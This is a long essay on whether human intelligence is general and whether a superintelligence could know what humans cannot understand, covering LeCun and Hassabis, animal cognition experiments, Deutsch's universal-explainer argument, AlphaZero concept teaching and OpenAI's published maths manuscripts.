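Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, where computers easily beat people because good play requires exploring a large tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough memory to do this well.

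Hassabis answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it meets, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) as "approximate Turing Machines". He found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, or build a Boeing 747.

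Two months later, LeCun set out his side of the dispute at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others (Goldfeder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains were equivalent, they add, it would make little difference, because with limited memory, time and attention people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does.

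Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides accept that brains are finite and that Carlsen does not play perfect chess. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what people do with the resources they have, so both can be correct.

LeCun has also made a factual claim about why people think they are general. In February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said it is because we "can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand". If this were true, our successes would be no evidence of generality, because we would never notice the problems we were missing. But he went on to list route planning, chess and solving equations as things humans do badly. People understand all three problems and wrote the programs that solve them. So people can describe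 problems they can't solve efficiently, which counts against his explanation of why we feel general. There may still be problems that nobody can describe, but his examples give no reason to think so.

### Counting the possible problems

LeCun's side uses a counting argument to support its claim that human abilities cover a tiny sliver of what is possible. Goldfeder and colleagues write that humans can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions, and LeCun posted the formula for the number of functions online.

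A Boolean function is a rule that gives a yes or a no for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. Two inputs have four combinations. A rule can give a yes or a no for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. With n inputs there are 2^n combinations and therefore 2^(2^n) functions. With three inputs there are 256 functions, with five there are more than four billion, and with ten the number has 309 digits.

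Suppose a brain has 10^14 connections between neurons and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains of this kind, and together they can represent at most that many functions. But 52 inputs have about 4.5 × 10^15 combinations, which makes about 2^(4.5 × 10^15) possible functions, and such brains could represent only a tiny fraction of them. The nerve from a single human eye has far more than 52 inputs, with about a million fibres.

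The count does show that no human could learn every possible function, but nothing else could either. Lloyd's limit for a litre of matter is about three thousand trillion times the memory in this example, yet a device that reached it could represent almost none of the possible functions of 103 or more inputs. The count therefore limits a superintelligence in the same way as it limits us, and we can't infer from it how far apart the two would be.

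Nearly all of these functions are also useless. Their answers follow no pattern, so no description of them is much shorter than a list of every answer. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal for AI research called "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They say they require usefulness to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks, but they don't define what counts as useful. To compare humans with machines, it would help to know the share of useful problems that each can solve, but the formula doesn't provide it.

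### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no free lunch theorem, which Chollet used to argue against an intelligence explosion. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a version for methods that search for the best option, and a similar result holds for learning.

The 16 functions of two inputs show why no learner can beat chance on average across all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen one function's answers for three of the four input combinations and has to predict the fourth. Two functions fit what it has seen, and they give different answers for the fourth combination, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same happens whichever three answers it has seen, so on average over all 16 functions it does no better than a coin toss. This remains true with more inputs or a cleverer learner.

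Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI general enough to do anything computable is not feasible. They also explain this by imagining an agent that must divide finite energy among infinitely many tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the energy for each shrinks towards zero.

The theorem supports a weaker claim than this because, as Yudkowsky told Chollet, it averages over worlds that mostly lack the patterns found in the real one. The idea of divided energy also assumes that each task needs its own share, but learning to read or do algebra helps with many tasks.

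They also offer evidence for specialisation besides the theorem. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but say it can also make a system worse at each of them. They point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on that one task. They doubt that a system trained both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match it, unless the system developed something like separate specialists inside itself. That may be good advice for engineers, but a superintelligence could consist of many specialists or build new ones as needed.

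Results about the difficulty of planning come closer to showing a real limit. Goldfeder and colleagues note that classical planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case. Extra speed then helps very little, as with Pinker's blind search through theories. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. This would limit any mind, but only on problems without shortcuts. People can plan in daily life because most of their problems have shortcuts, and a mind that found more of them than we do could plan much further ahead.

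Neither side in the dispute thinks humans are the limit. If human abilities are as specialised as LeCun believes, machines may be able to learn many useful tasks that humans can't, and so gain some of the new abilities that the extension model predicts. Hassabis puts brains and AI models in the same theoretical class, but he doesn't expect them to remain equals. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported his view of the state of AI in 2026. Two approximate Turing machines can differ as much as a clerk with a pencil and a supercomputer. The fact that both could carry out the same steps does not show that the clerk could come to understand everything the supercomputer worked out, as Deutsch's stronger claim about explanation implies.

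## What set humans apart from other animals?

If universality in the mathematical sense doesn't separate people from dogs, something else must, since only people build nuclear reactors and sign contracts. Both models of superintelligence depend on what that difference is. Researchers have offered three main explanations: humans think in a new way, they have a larger brain of an old design, or they build on what earlier generations learned.

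Alan Turing suggested in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that minds might have a threshold like that of an atomic pile, as early nuclear reactors were called. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a few reactions, which soon die away. In a large enough pile, each reaction triggers more than one other on average, so the chain keeps growing. Animal minds seemed to Turing to be "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put into one leads on average to less than one further idea. He thought most human minds were sub-critical too, but that a small proportion could turn a single idea into a whole theory.

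Suppose each idea leads to r further ideas on average. If r is below one, a single idea produces a total of 1/(1 − r) ideas, including itself. That makes 2 ideas when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once r passes one, the chain can grow without limit. A tiny improvement near the threshold can therefore have an enormous effect, and defenders of the extension model say this happened in the change from apes to humans. A mind can cross this threshold only once, which fits the bounded-step model. But minds above it can still differ greatly in how many ideas they produce. In the hundredth round, a chain produces about 3 new ideas if r is 1.01 and nearly 14,000 if r is 1.1.

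Turing had no measurements and called the comparison a simile. It doesn't tell us what pushed humans over the threshold, if there was one.

### A new kind of thought

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, reviewed the experimental literature and concluded that he was wrong. Many animals can learn that two objects look the same, but Penn and colleagues argue that they cannot reason about relations between relations. For example, a person sees that a bird is to a birdhouse as a dog is to a doghouse, although birds don't look like dogs.

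Penn and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in how closely a mind approximates a "physical symbol system", the computer scientist Allen Newell's term for a machine that builds and rearranges structures of symbols by following rules. Newell held that such machines are universal. If Penn and colleagues are right, the line between animals and humans falls roughly where Aaronson's objection requires. But approximation is a matter of degree, so their account leaves room for minds that approximate such a system more closely than ours do.

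Grammar is one way to test for a difference in kind, because people put phrases inside other phrases, as in "the cat the dog chased ran". Fitch and Hauser (2004), in *Computational Constraints on Syntactic Processing in a Nonhuman Primate*, tested cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. The monkeys heard strings of meaningless syllables in a woman's voice (A) and a man's voice (B). In one grammar the voices alternated, as in ABAB. In the other, all the As came before an equal number of Bs, as in AABB. A finite automaton can check the alternating pattern at any length, but it can't check for equal numbers at every length, for the same reason it can't match brackets.

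The tamarins listened to one of the two grammars in the evening. The next morning, Fitch and Hauser played them new strings and watched whether they looked towards the loudspeaker when a string broke the rule. The tamarins noticed violations of the alternating grammar but not of the other, while adult humans learned both easily.

The test didn't require anyone to put phrases inside phrases, so the result didn't establish a clean line between monkeys and people. Perruchet and Rey, in *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?*, repeated the human half of the experiment and found that people had learned the strings without using the embedded structure. A listener can pass by counting syllables or by noticing where the voice changes. The strings were also short, and a finite automaton can handle strings up to any fixed length, so even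 a perfect score would not have shown that humans are a different kind of machine.

Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, designed a test in which counting doesn't help. They showed four brackets at random places on a touch screen and trained subjects to touch them in a set order, { ( ) } for one list and { [ ] } for another. They then tested the subjects on the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], which had never appeared together. Any order now counted as correct, so a subject's choices showed which rule it had learned. A subject that had learned to put one pair inside another would choose ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ], while one that had learned only that opening brackets come early and closing brackets come late would choose the crossed order ( [ ) ] just as often.

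Random touching would produce a nested order about 8 percent of the time. Ten American adults produced one on 93 percent of trials. The figure was 63 percent for 37 adults of the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia, and 43 percent for 50 American children aged three to five. Three rhesus macaques produced nested orders on 26 percent of trials, but they produced crossed orders equally often, so they had probably learned only the positions.

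After Ferrigno and colleagues trained the monkeys on two more lists, two of the three clearly preferred nested orders to crossed ones. One of them, Beyoncé, then chose nested over crossed orders by 34 to 16 with brackets she had never seen before. One monkey with the ability is enough to show that it isn't uniquely human, though a sample of three can't show how common it is among monkeys.

The monkeys still needed far more training than the children. They averaged 1,368 trials for each of the original lists, while the researchers excluded any child who needed more than 20 trials per list. The test also used only one pair nested inside another, and nobody knows whether monkeys could go deeper. People can't go much deeper without paper. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, note that readers already struggle with "the senator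 the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

Cantlon and Piantadosi, who also worked on the bracket experiment, find similarly mixed results in reasoning about relations. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can pass tests that other chimpanzees fail. Children younger than four often need words for these relations to pass, too. Crows and their relatives have passed some of the tests without symbols. But chimpanzees and rooks that learn to get food out of a tube while avoiding a trap can't apply the lesson to a tube that looks quite different, whereas children of four or five soon can.

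Chimpanzees' success with tokens supports Gentner and Christie's (2008) reply to Penn and colleagues. Gentner and Christie agreed that humans have an extraordinary ability to reason about relations, but argued that this inborn ability and language strengthen each other. A word makes a relation easier to think about, which makes further words easier to learn. If so, part of what looks like the result of a new kind of brain comes from language, an invention that people pass on.

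The experiments suggest that other animals have some of the same abilities as humans but learn more slowly and lose track sooner. That makes it more plausible that humans differ from other animals in amount of brainpower, which can keep increasing, than in kind. An unbridgeable difference in kind would have been good evidence for the bounded-step model, because nothing in the theory of computation suggests a further kind above the human one.

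### A larger brain of the same design

In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men aged 50 to 71, with about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. They used a method she had developed, which turns brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, so that researchers can count the nuclei in a small sample and multiply. Textbooks had for decades given a figure of about 100 billion neurons, without a proper count behind it. The measured total is close to what one would expect for any primate with a brain that size. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a chimpanzee's cortex has six or seven billion neurons.

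An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, so the total number clearly isn't what set humans apart. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and its cortex has only about 5.6 billion. Herculano-Houzel therefore looks to the cortex to explain human abilities. But in 2014 other researchers, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, the number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation either.

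Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that greater information capacity set humans apart from other animals, meaning how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They think a genetic change that packed more neurons into the cortex is enough to explain language, mathematics, complex tools and other distinctively human abilities.

Their evidence includes simple tasks that don't depend on any talent thought to be unique to humans. In one, the subject has to pick the odd object out of three. Monkeys reached 90 percent accuracy after 3,508 trials and chimpanzees after 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials, and six-year-olds needed 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Memories of a list of items also fade about three times faster in pigeons than in monkeys, and three times faster in monkeys than in people. Children may have an unfair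 advantage in some of these tests, since they can put a rule into words and may guess what an adult wants, but that can hardly explain the differences among the other animals.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how an increase in memory could produce a new ability. To notice that ABBA and CDDC follow the same pattern, a mind must hold four items at once. They ran a program that searches for the shortest rule that would generate a given sequence. For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner can do no better than memorise. Rules become useful only when the learner can hold more than four or five items. A modest increase in memory could thus turn an animal that memorises into one that looks for rules. The calculation shows that this is possible, though not that it happened to our ancestors.

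If it did happen, chimpanzees should have less working memory (the memory that holds information while we use it) than we do. Vinding claims they have more, and uses this to argue that humans are not simply smarter animals.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, in which Inoue and Matsuzawa taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. They compared two of the chimpanzees with nine university students on a memory test. Five numerals appeared briefly on a screen before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young male called Ayumu got about 79 percent right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen. No student scored close to that. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

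Ayumu, however, had practised extensively on earlier versions of the task, and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice and found that they matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010) pointed out that this wasn't quite fair to Ayumu, because the two people had practised at 210 milliseconds and he had not. They repeated the comparison with two students who had practised adequately, and both did substantially better than Ayumu. Matsuzawa has maintained that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on a version with nine numerals, but even if that is true, it concerns one exceptional animal on one kind of task.

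Vinding's claim is therefore much too strong, but how far chimpanzees fall short is also unclear. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) estimate in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, comparable to a child of four or five, while humans can hold about seven. Read originally inferred the figure of two from how chimpanzees crack nuts. In a different experiment, chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The researchers report in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* that the best performers remembered at least four boxes and one young chimpanzee more than seven. If that result holds, some chimpanzees have the memory capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi's calculation requires, even though they don't do algebra.

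Of the three explanations, scale gives the most support to the extension model. If extra capacity produced new abilities once, it might do so again, and engineers can add memory far more easily than evolution could. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. But the threshold in their calculation is the point at which looking for rules becomes worthwhile, and humans are already past it. Cantlon and Piantadosi don't describe a higher threshold. People also have ways of fitting long rules into a small memory. The word "hundred", for example, saves us from thinking of ten tens.

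### Knowledge that accumulates

A larger brain may matter mainly because it lets an animal learn from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests covered the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

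On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent right, and the orangutans got 59 percent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 percent right, and both species of ape got only about a third right. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

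Some critics thought the social tests favoured the children, because the experimenters were human and the children had a parent in the room. The children were also only two and a half. If Read and colleagues are right that an adult chimpanzee has the working memory of a child of four or five, Herrmann's team tested the children before the human advantage in memory had appeared. Equal scores on physical tasks at that age don't show that adult humans and chimpanzees have equally powerful brains. The study still shows that the social difference appears early, before children could have learned most of what adults know.

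Cantlon and Piantadosi think even this difference may be due to capacity. An animal working alone can repeat a step as often as it likes, but one that learns by watching has to keep up with the teacher. They add that apes don't reach the level of human children even when people give them much more social contact than usual.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts much more weight on shared knowledge. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his view that people are clever because they can draw on a "cultural brain", which communities build up by exchanging information over many generations. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2024), Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna deny that human brilliance comes from innate brainpower. Henrich has written that we stand on "a very large pyramid of hobbits" rather than the shoulders of giants, meaning that we build on the work of many ordinary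 people rather than a few geniuses.

Henrich supports this with stories of European explorers who died in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, in the country of the Yandruwandha. They had seen local people eat a fern called nardoo, so they ate large amounts of it. But they apparently didn't follow all the steps the Yandruwandha used to make it safe, and they wasted away. Their intelligence and Victorian knowledge weren't enough for them to work out how to prepare it. Stories like this show how much people depend on knowledge passed down to them. They are less useful for explaining why chimpanzees haven't built up a similar store of knowledge, because that explanation still requires some difference between the animals themselves.

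Turing's simile also applies to groups. A person who produces only 0.2 new ideas for each idea received is far below the threshold of one. But if every new idea reaches ten such people, together they produce two more, and the chain grows. Similarly, adding enough uranium makes a pile critical, even if the uranium is no better than before. On this reading, human societies became critical, and Turing could have been right that most individuals never do.

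This would help to explain why cleverness brings other animals so little power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than the lions and leopards they live among, yet lions and leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the landscape for their own purposes. If power increased steadily with intelligence, we would expect chimpanzees to reshape it at least a little. Cleverness seems to matter a great deal above some threshold and not very much below it. The post's author thinks a similar threshold might lie between us and AI, but sees no good reason to be 90 percent confident that it does.

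The timing of human history also supports the cultural explanation. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. Making these sequences took about as much information capacity as making the earliest forerunners of cuneiform, the writing of ancient Mesopotamia, which appeared some 35,000 years later. People evidently had the brains for such a system long before they had cities and accounts to keep. But humans were already more powerful than apes before they had farms, since people with stone tools had settled every continent except Antarctica.

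If culture is the main explanation, another step of the same size would depend on a better way of accumulating knowledge, and a better brain alone would not be enough. A very clever machine with no access to libraries, instruments or other minds might do as badly as Burke and Wills.

### Could it happen again?

Vinding accepts much of the cultural explanation and argues from it that the step can't be repeated. He calls the arrival of symbolic language and cumulative technology a change from zero to one. Physicists can still improve their predictions of how the planets move, but only slightly, because those predictions are already so accurate. Biologists may refine the theory of evolution, but nobody can again go from having no such theory to having one. Machines could harvest more energy and store more information than we do, but in Vinding's view that would only extend what humans have begun.

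He adds that chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, whereas we already know a good deal about any possible future mind, since it would have to obey the laws of physics and probably those of economics. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who goes further and says that we could understand what might happen 10 million years from now far better than humans who lived before symbolic reasoning could have understood our lives.

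Vinding is right that the first invention of language can't be repeated, but the same is true of every new ability. The first animals with eyes went from no sight to sight, and no later improvement in eyesight could repeat that step. An observer at the time might have concluded that only sharper eyes were still to come, and would have failed to foresee language. Vinding's argument doesn't rule out a further step, though it would have to be a different one, and we would find it hard to name an ability that no creature has yet had.

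Vinding's examples also come from sciences in which people have done unusually well. Doctors know that evolution drives the growth of cancers but still can't cure most of them once they have spread. A mind that filled such gaps would, in his terms, only be refining human knowledge of biology, but patients might find the change as dramatic as the arrival of evolutionary theory. The human step also didn't start quite from zero, since chimpanzees learn techniques from one another and some have learned to use symbols. If that step greatly increased an existing ability, a machine could perhaps increase it again.

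AI systems might do this by sharing knowledge better than people can. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and that every new expert has to start from the beginning. A trained AI system can be copied within minutes, with everything it has learned. Human learning is slow even at its most impressive. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people learn about 2,000 bits of information a day about the meanings of words, roughly the content of a 250-character message.

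The post's author replied that it isn't obvious how much this matters, because starting to accumulate knowledge, which chimpanzees barely do, might be a much bigger change than doing it faster or more completely. Another commenter thought only speed was left to improve. In Turing's terms, both think humans have already passed the threshold. But above the threshold even small differences in r compound, so a society of AI systems could get far ahead of human science without being a new kind of mind.

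Language models have not yet shown that they can do this independently, because they learned most of what they know from human-written text. Another commenter remarks that someone with today's chips and code in 1950 might not have got very far without the internet to train on. AI systems can therefore catch up with human culture much faster than a child does, but to go beyond it they have to make their own discoveries.

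## Could a superintelligence know things that humans cannot understand?

If AI systems make discoveries, people may not be able to understand them. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality could be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch, who calls humans universal explainers, thinks this is impossible. His argument is about understanding, so it goes further than any result in the theory of computation.

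### Deutsch's dilemma

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the shortage, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that they lack something no amount of speed or memory could replace, Deutsch thinks the claim is really that part of the world has no explanation, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. He writes that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain need never have given up the myth of Persephone, the ancient Greek explanation of winter.

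The second half of the dilemma leaves out the possibility that something has a good explanation that humans can't grasp. Chimpanzees can't grasp quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. To rule out such an explanation, Deutsch has to show that humans can understand whatever any other mind can, which is the point in dispute. He is right, though, that "it's beyond us" is a bad answer to any particular puzzle, since people could say it about every puzzle and never learn anything.

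Deutsch's reason for treating humans differently from chimpanzees is what he calls the jump to universality. Number systems are one of his examples. A system that needs a new symbol for each larger unit eventually runs out of symbols. With ten digits whose values depend on their position, people can write any whole number, and no later system can write more of them. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations also arrived in a single jump, so a creature has either all of it or none.

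This ability is more than computational universality, because a universal computer runs whatever program it is given, but a universal explainer has to come up with the ideas. The example of numbers also shows that a system is universal only for a certain set of things. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, yet no finite string of them gives the exact square root of two. This is a weakness in the argument because nobody has defined the set of all explanations, so nobody can check whether humans can reach every one.

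If the ability is all or nothing, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human thinking, would have the same ability as we do. Deutsch's "guess" is that any AGI would be a person. It might think much faster, but people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He wrote in 2011 that better chatbots would not be a step towards AGI, because getting better at pretending to think is not the same as coming closer to thinking.

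Deutsch still didn't regard ChatGPT as an AGI when he spoke with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at an event in Berlin in September 2025. Altman asked what he would think if a future model worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had chosen and solved the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him that such a model was an AGI.

### Could anyone have invented quantum computing?

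Deutsch gives a fuller version of the argument in Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He divides the question into hardware and software. He sees no hardware obstacle that technology couldn't remove, because the brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory. If someone were born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, a device could replace it by computing the signals that part would normally exchange with its neighbours.

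Dwarkesh Patel replied by citing a literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level, which means they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing, as Deutsch did. If they couldn't have, then not all humans are universal explainers.

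Deutsch answered that they could, in principle. Some people have brain damage severe enough to prevent it, but he thinks a problem affecting a quarter of the population must be in the software, by which he means people's ideas, interests and ways of thinking. A friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it, while Deutsch's relatives learned new languages quickly when they were forced to migrate. He thinks someone who can't read a driving licence is in a similar position, but with a whole intellectual culture to learn instead of a language.

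Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which is hard to explain if upbringing and choice matter so much. Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly respond to something about a child's appearance, which twins share. That explanation is strained, but his view doesn't depend on it. Traits that run in families can still be changed, as glasses correct short sight, and twin studies cover only existing kinds of upbringing, so they don't show what the best possible teaching would achieve.

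Deutsch also guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, even though it has much less memory than a human. If so, his argument about hardware applies to apes too and doesn't set humans apart. The difference must lie entirely in the software, and for that Deutsch has only his conjecture of a single jump. A supporter of the extension model could accept his argument about hardware and add that humans might need rewiring too before they could understand what a superintelligence knows.

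### How much can a person think about at once?

The other half of the dilemma, in which computers and paper make up for our limits, is open to a more practical objection. A notebook can store as many facts as we like, but we have to hold facts in mind to see how they fit together, and working memory holds very few at once.

The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people can't repeat the items to themselves or combine them into groups. In a 1997 experiment, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel briefly showed people a set of coloured squares, then showed the set again and asked whether one had changed colour. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares and made more and more mistakes from four upwards.

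These tests measure how much people can hold in memory, and writing things down can make up for that limit. Graeme Halford and his colleagues came closer to testing understanding in 2005. They asked people who were used to reading statistics to interpret bar charts in which several factors affected one another. For example, a chart might show that people prefer fresh cake to frozen, that this preference is stronger for chocolate cake, and that the difference chocolate makes depends on whether the cake has icing. Accuracy fell when the number of factors rose from three to four, and with five it was no better than chance. The information was already in the charts, so writing it down would not have helped.

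People get around the limit on working memory by grouping items. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues trained a student known as S.F. for about 20 months, and the number of digits he could repeat rose from seven to nearly 80. He was a keen runner and memorised groups of digits as race times. His memory for letters stayed at about six, so he had learned to put more into each item without enlarging his working memory.

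Explanations do something similar, letting an economist think about inflation without keeping thousands of prices in mind. Deutsch could therefore reply that a good theory turns an unmanageable number of facts into a few ideas, and that people can repeat the process for as long as they like. This works whenever a subject can be broken into parts that make sense separately. The objection applies only to the kind of problem Bostrom had in mind, in which the parts depend on one another too much to be understood separately, and nobody has yet produced a clear example of an important one.

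Time also limits what a person can understand. Ten thousand facts form about 50 million pairs, and a person who spent ten seconds on each pair would need nearly 16 years without sleep. By the end they would have forgotten most of what they had seen. Deutsch's answer is to add hardware to the brain, but Patel doubts this would be as easy as Deutsch supposes. Nobody can yet add working memory to a brain. If someone does, Deutsch may be right about the people who have it, but the rest of us would still need them to explain their ideas in a form that fits into our own working memory.

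### Following the steps without understanding them

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to copy out the right answers without understanding the questions or the answers. Philosophers still argue about whether the man, the book and the room together understand Chinese, but hardly anyone thinks the man does.

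A clerk who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position. Deutsch distinguishes running a program from understanding an idea, so he needs a separate claim about explanation. He could add that the person in the room might question the program until its answers made sense, but he would need to argue that they eventually would. We normally judge that people understand an idea if they can apply it to a new case, notice a mistake in it or explain it to someone else. People can often do one of these without the others, so understanding comes in degrees, and a human might grasp part of what a superintelligence knew.

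### Can we understand a mind without predicting it?

Robin Hanson thinks we can understand much about a "diverse zoo of possible minds", many of them more capable than ours in many ways. In the passage that Vinding quotes, he reasons that humans, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind that are mature enough for this.

Ramez Naam imagines our descendants surrounding a star with a single giant computer. We can already use physics to calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime and how long a message would take to reach another such machine, whereas no goldfish can work out anything like this about us.

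Hanson and Naam have a good reply to the claim that we would understand nothing about a superintelligence, but their examples concern the general nature of a mind rather than its particular plans. Similarly, someone could know how much electricity a rival company uses, how many people it employs and what economists say about competition, and still have no idea what the company is planning.

Yudkowsky calls a mind "cognitively uncontainable" if we can't anticipate all the options open to it. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is containable because we can list every move, but a chess grandmaster is uncontainable for a beginner, who can predict that the grandmaster will win but not how. Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which we wouldn't see that a plan would work even if we were shown it in advance. His example is the design of an air conditioner sent to the eleventh century.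 A good craftsman might manage to build it, but he wouldn't expect cold air to come out because he wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas.

But the craftsman could have learned the physics. Even the stronger form requires only that we don't know something yet, so a superintelligence could keep surprising us even if Deutsch is right that we could eventually understand everything it did.

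### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn ideas that a machine found first. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched these numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from worse ones it had considered, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. To find new concepts, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped patterns that the human games already explained well. They also trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in positions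 it hadn't seen.

Four leading grandmasters then each solved a set of puzzles based on a few of the concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves for puzzles of the same type, and tried a new set. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero preferred. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. The grandmasters saw moves but no explanations, so they could have learned to imitate a style of play without understanding why it worked.

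Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that could be taught, so they discarded any that the weaker program couldn't learn. Their experiment gives some evidence that people can learn new ideas from a superhuman program. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero also has ideas that people could never learn, because those would probably have been discarded.

### What have mathematicians verified?

Mathematics offers a larger test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

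Many have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results. An earlier count, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), was 127 of the 372, or 34 percent.

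The rest depend on human checking, which has already found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had ruined the argument in one, and the other two relied on that manuscript. By mid-October OpenAI had corrected at least a dozen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

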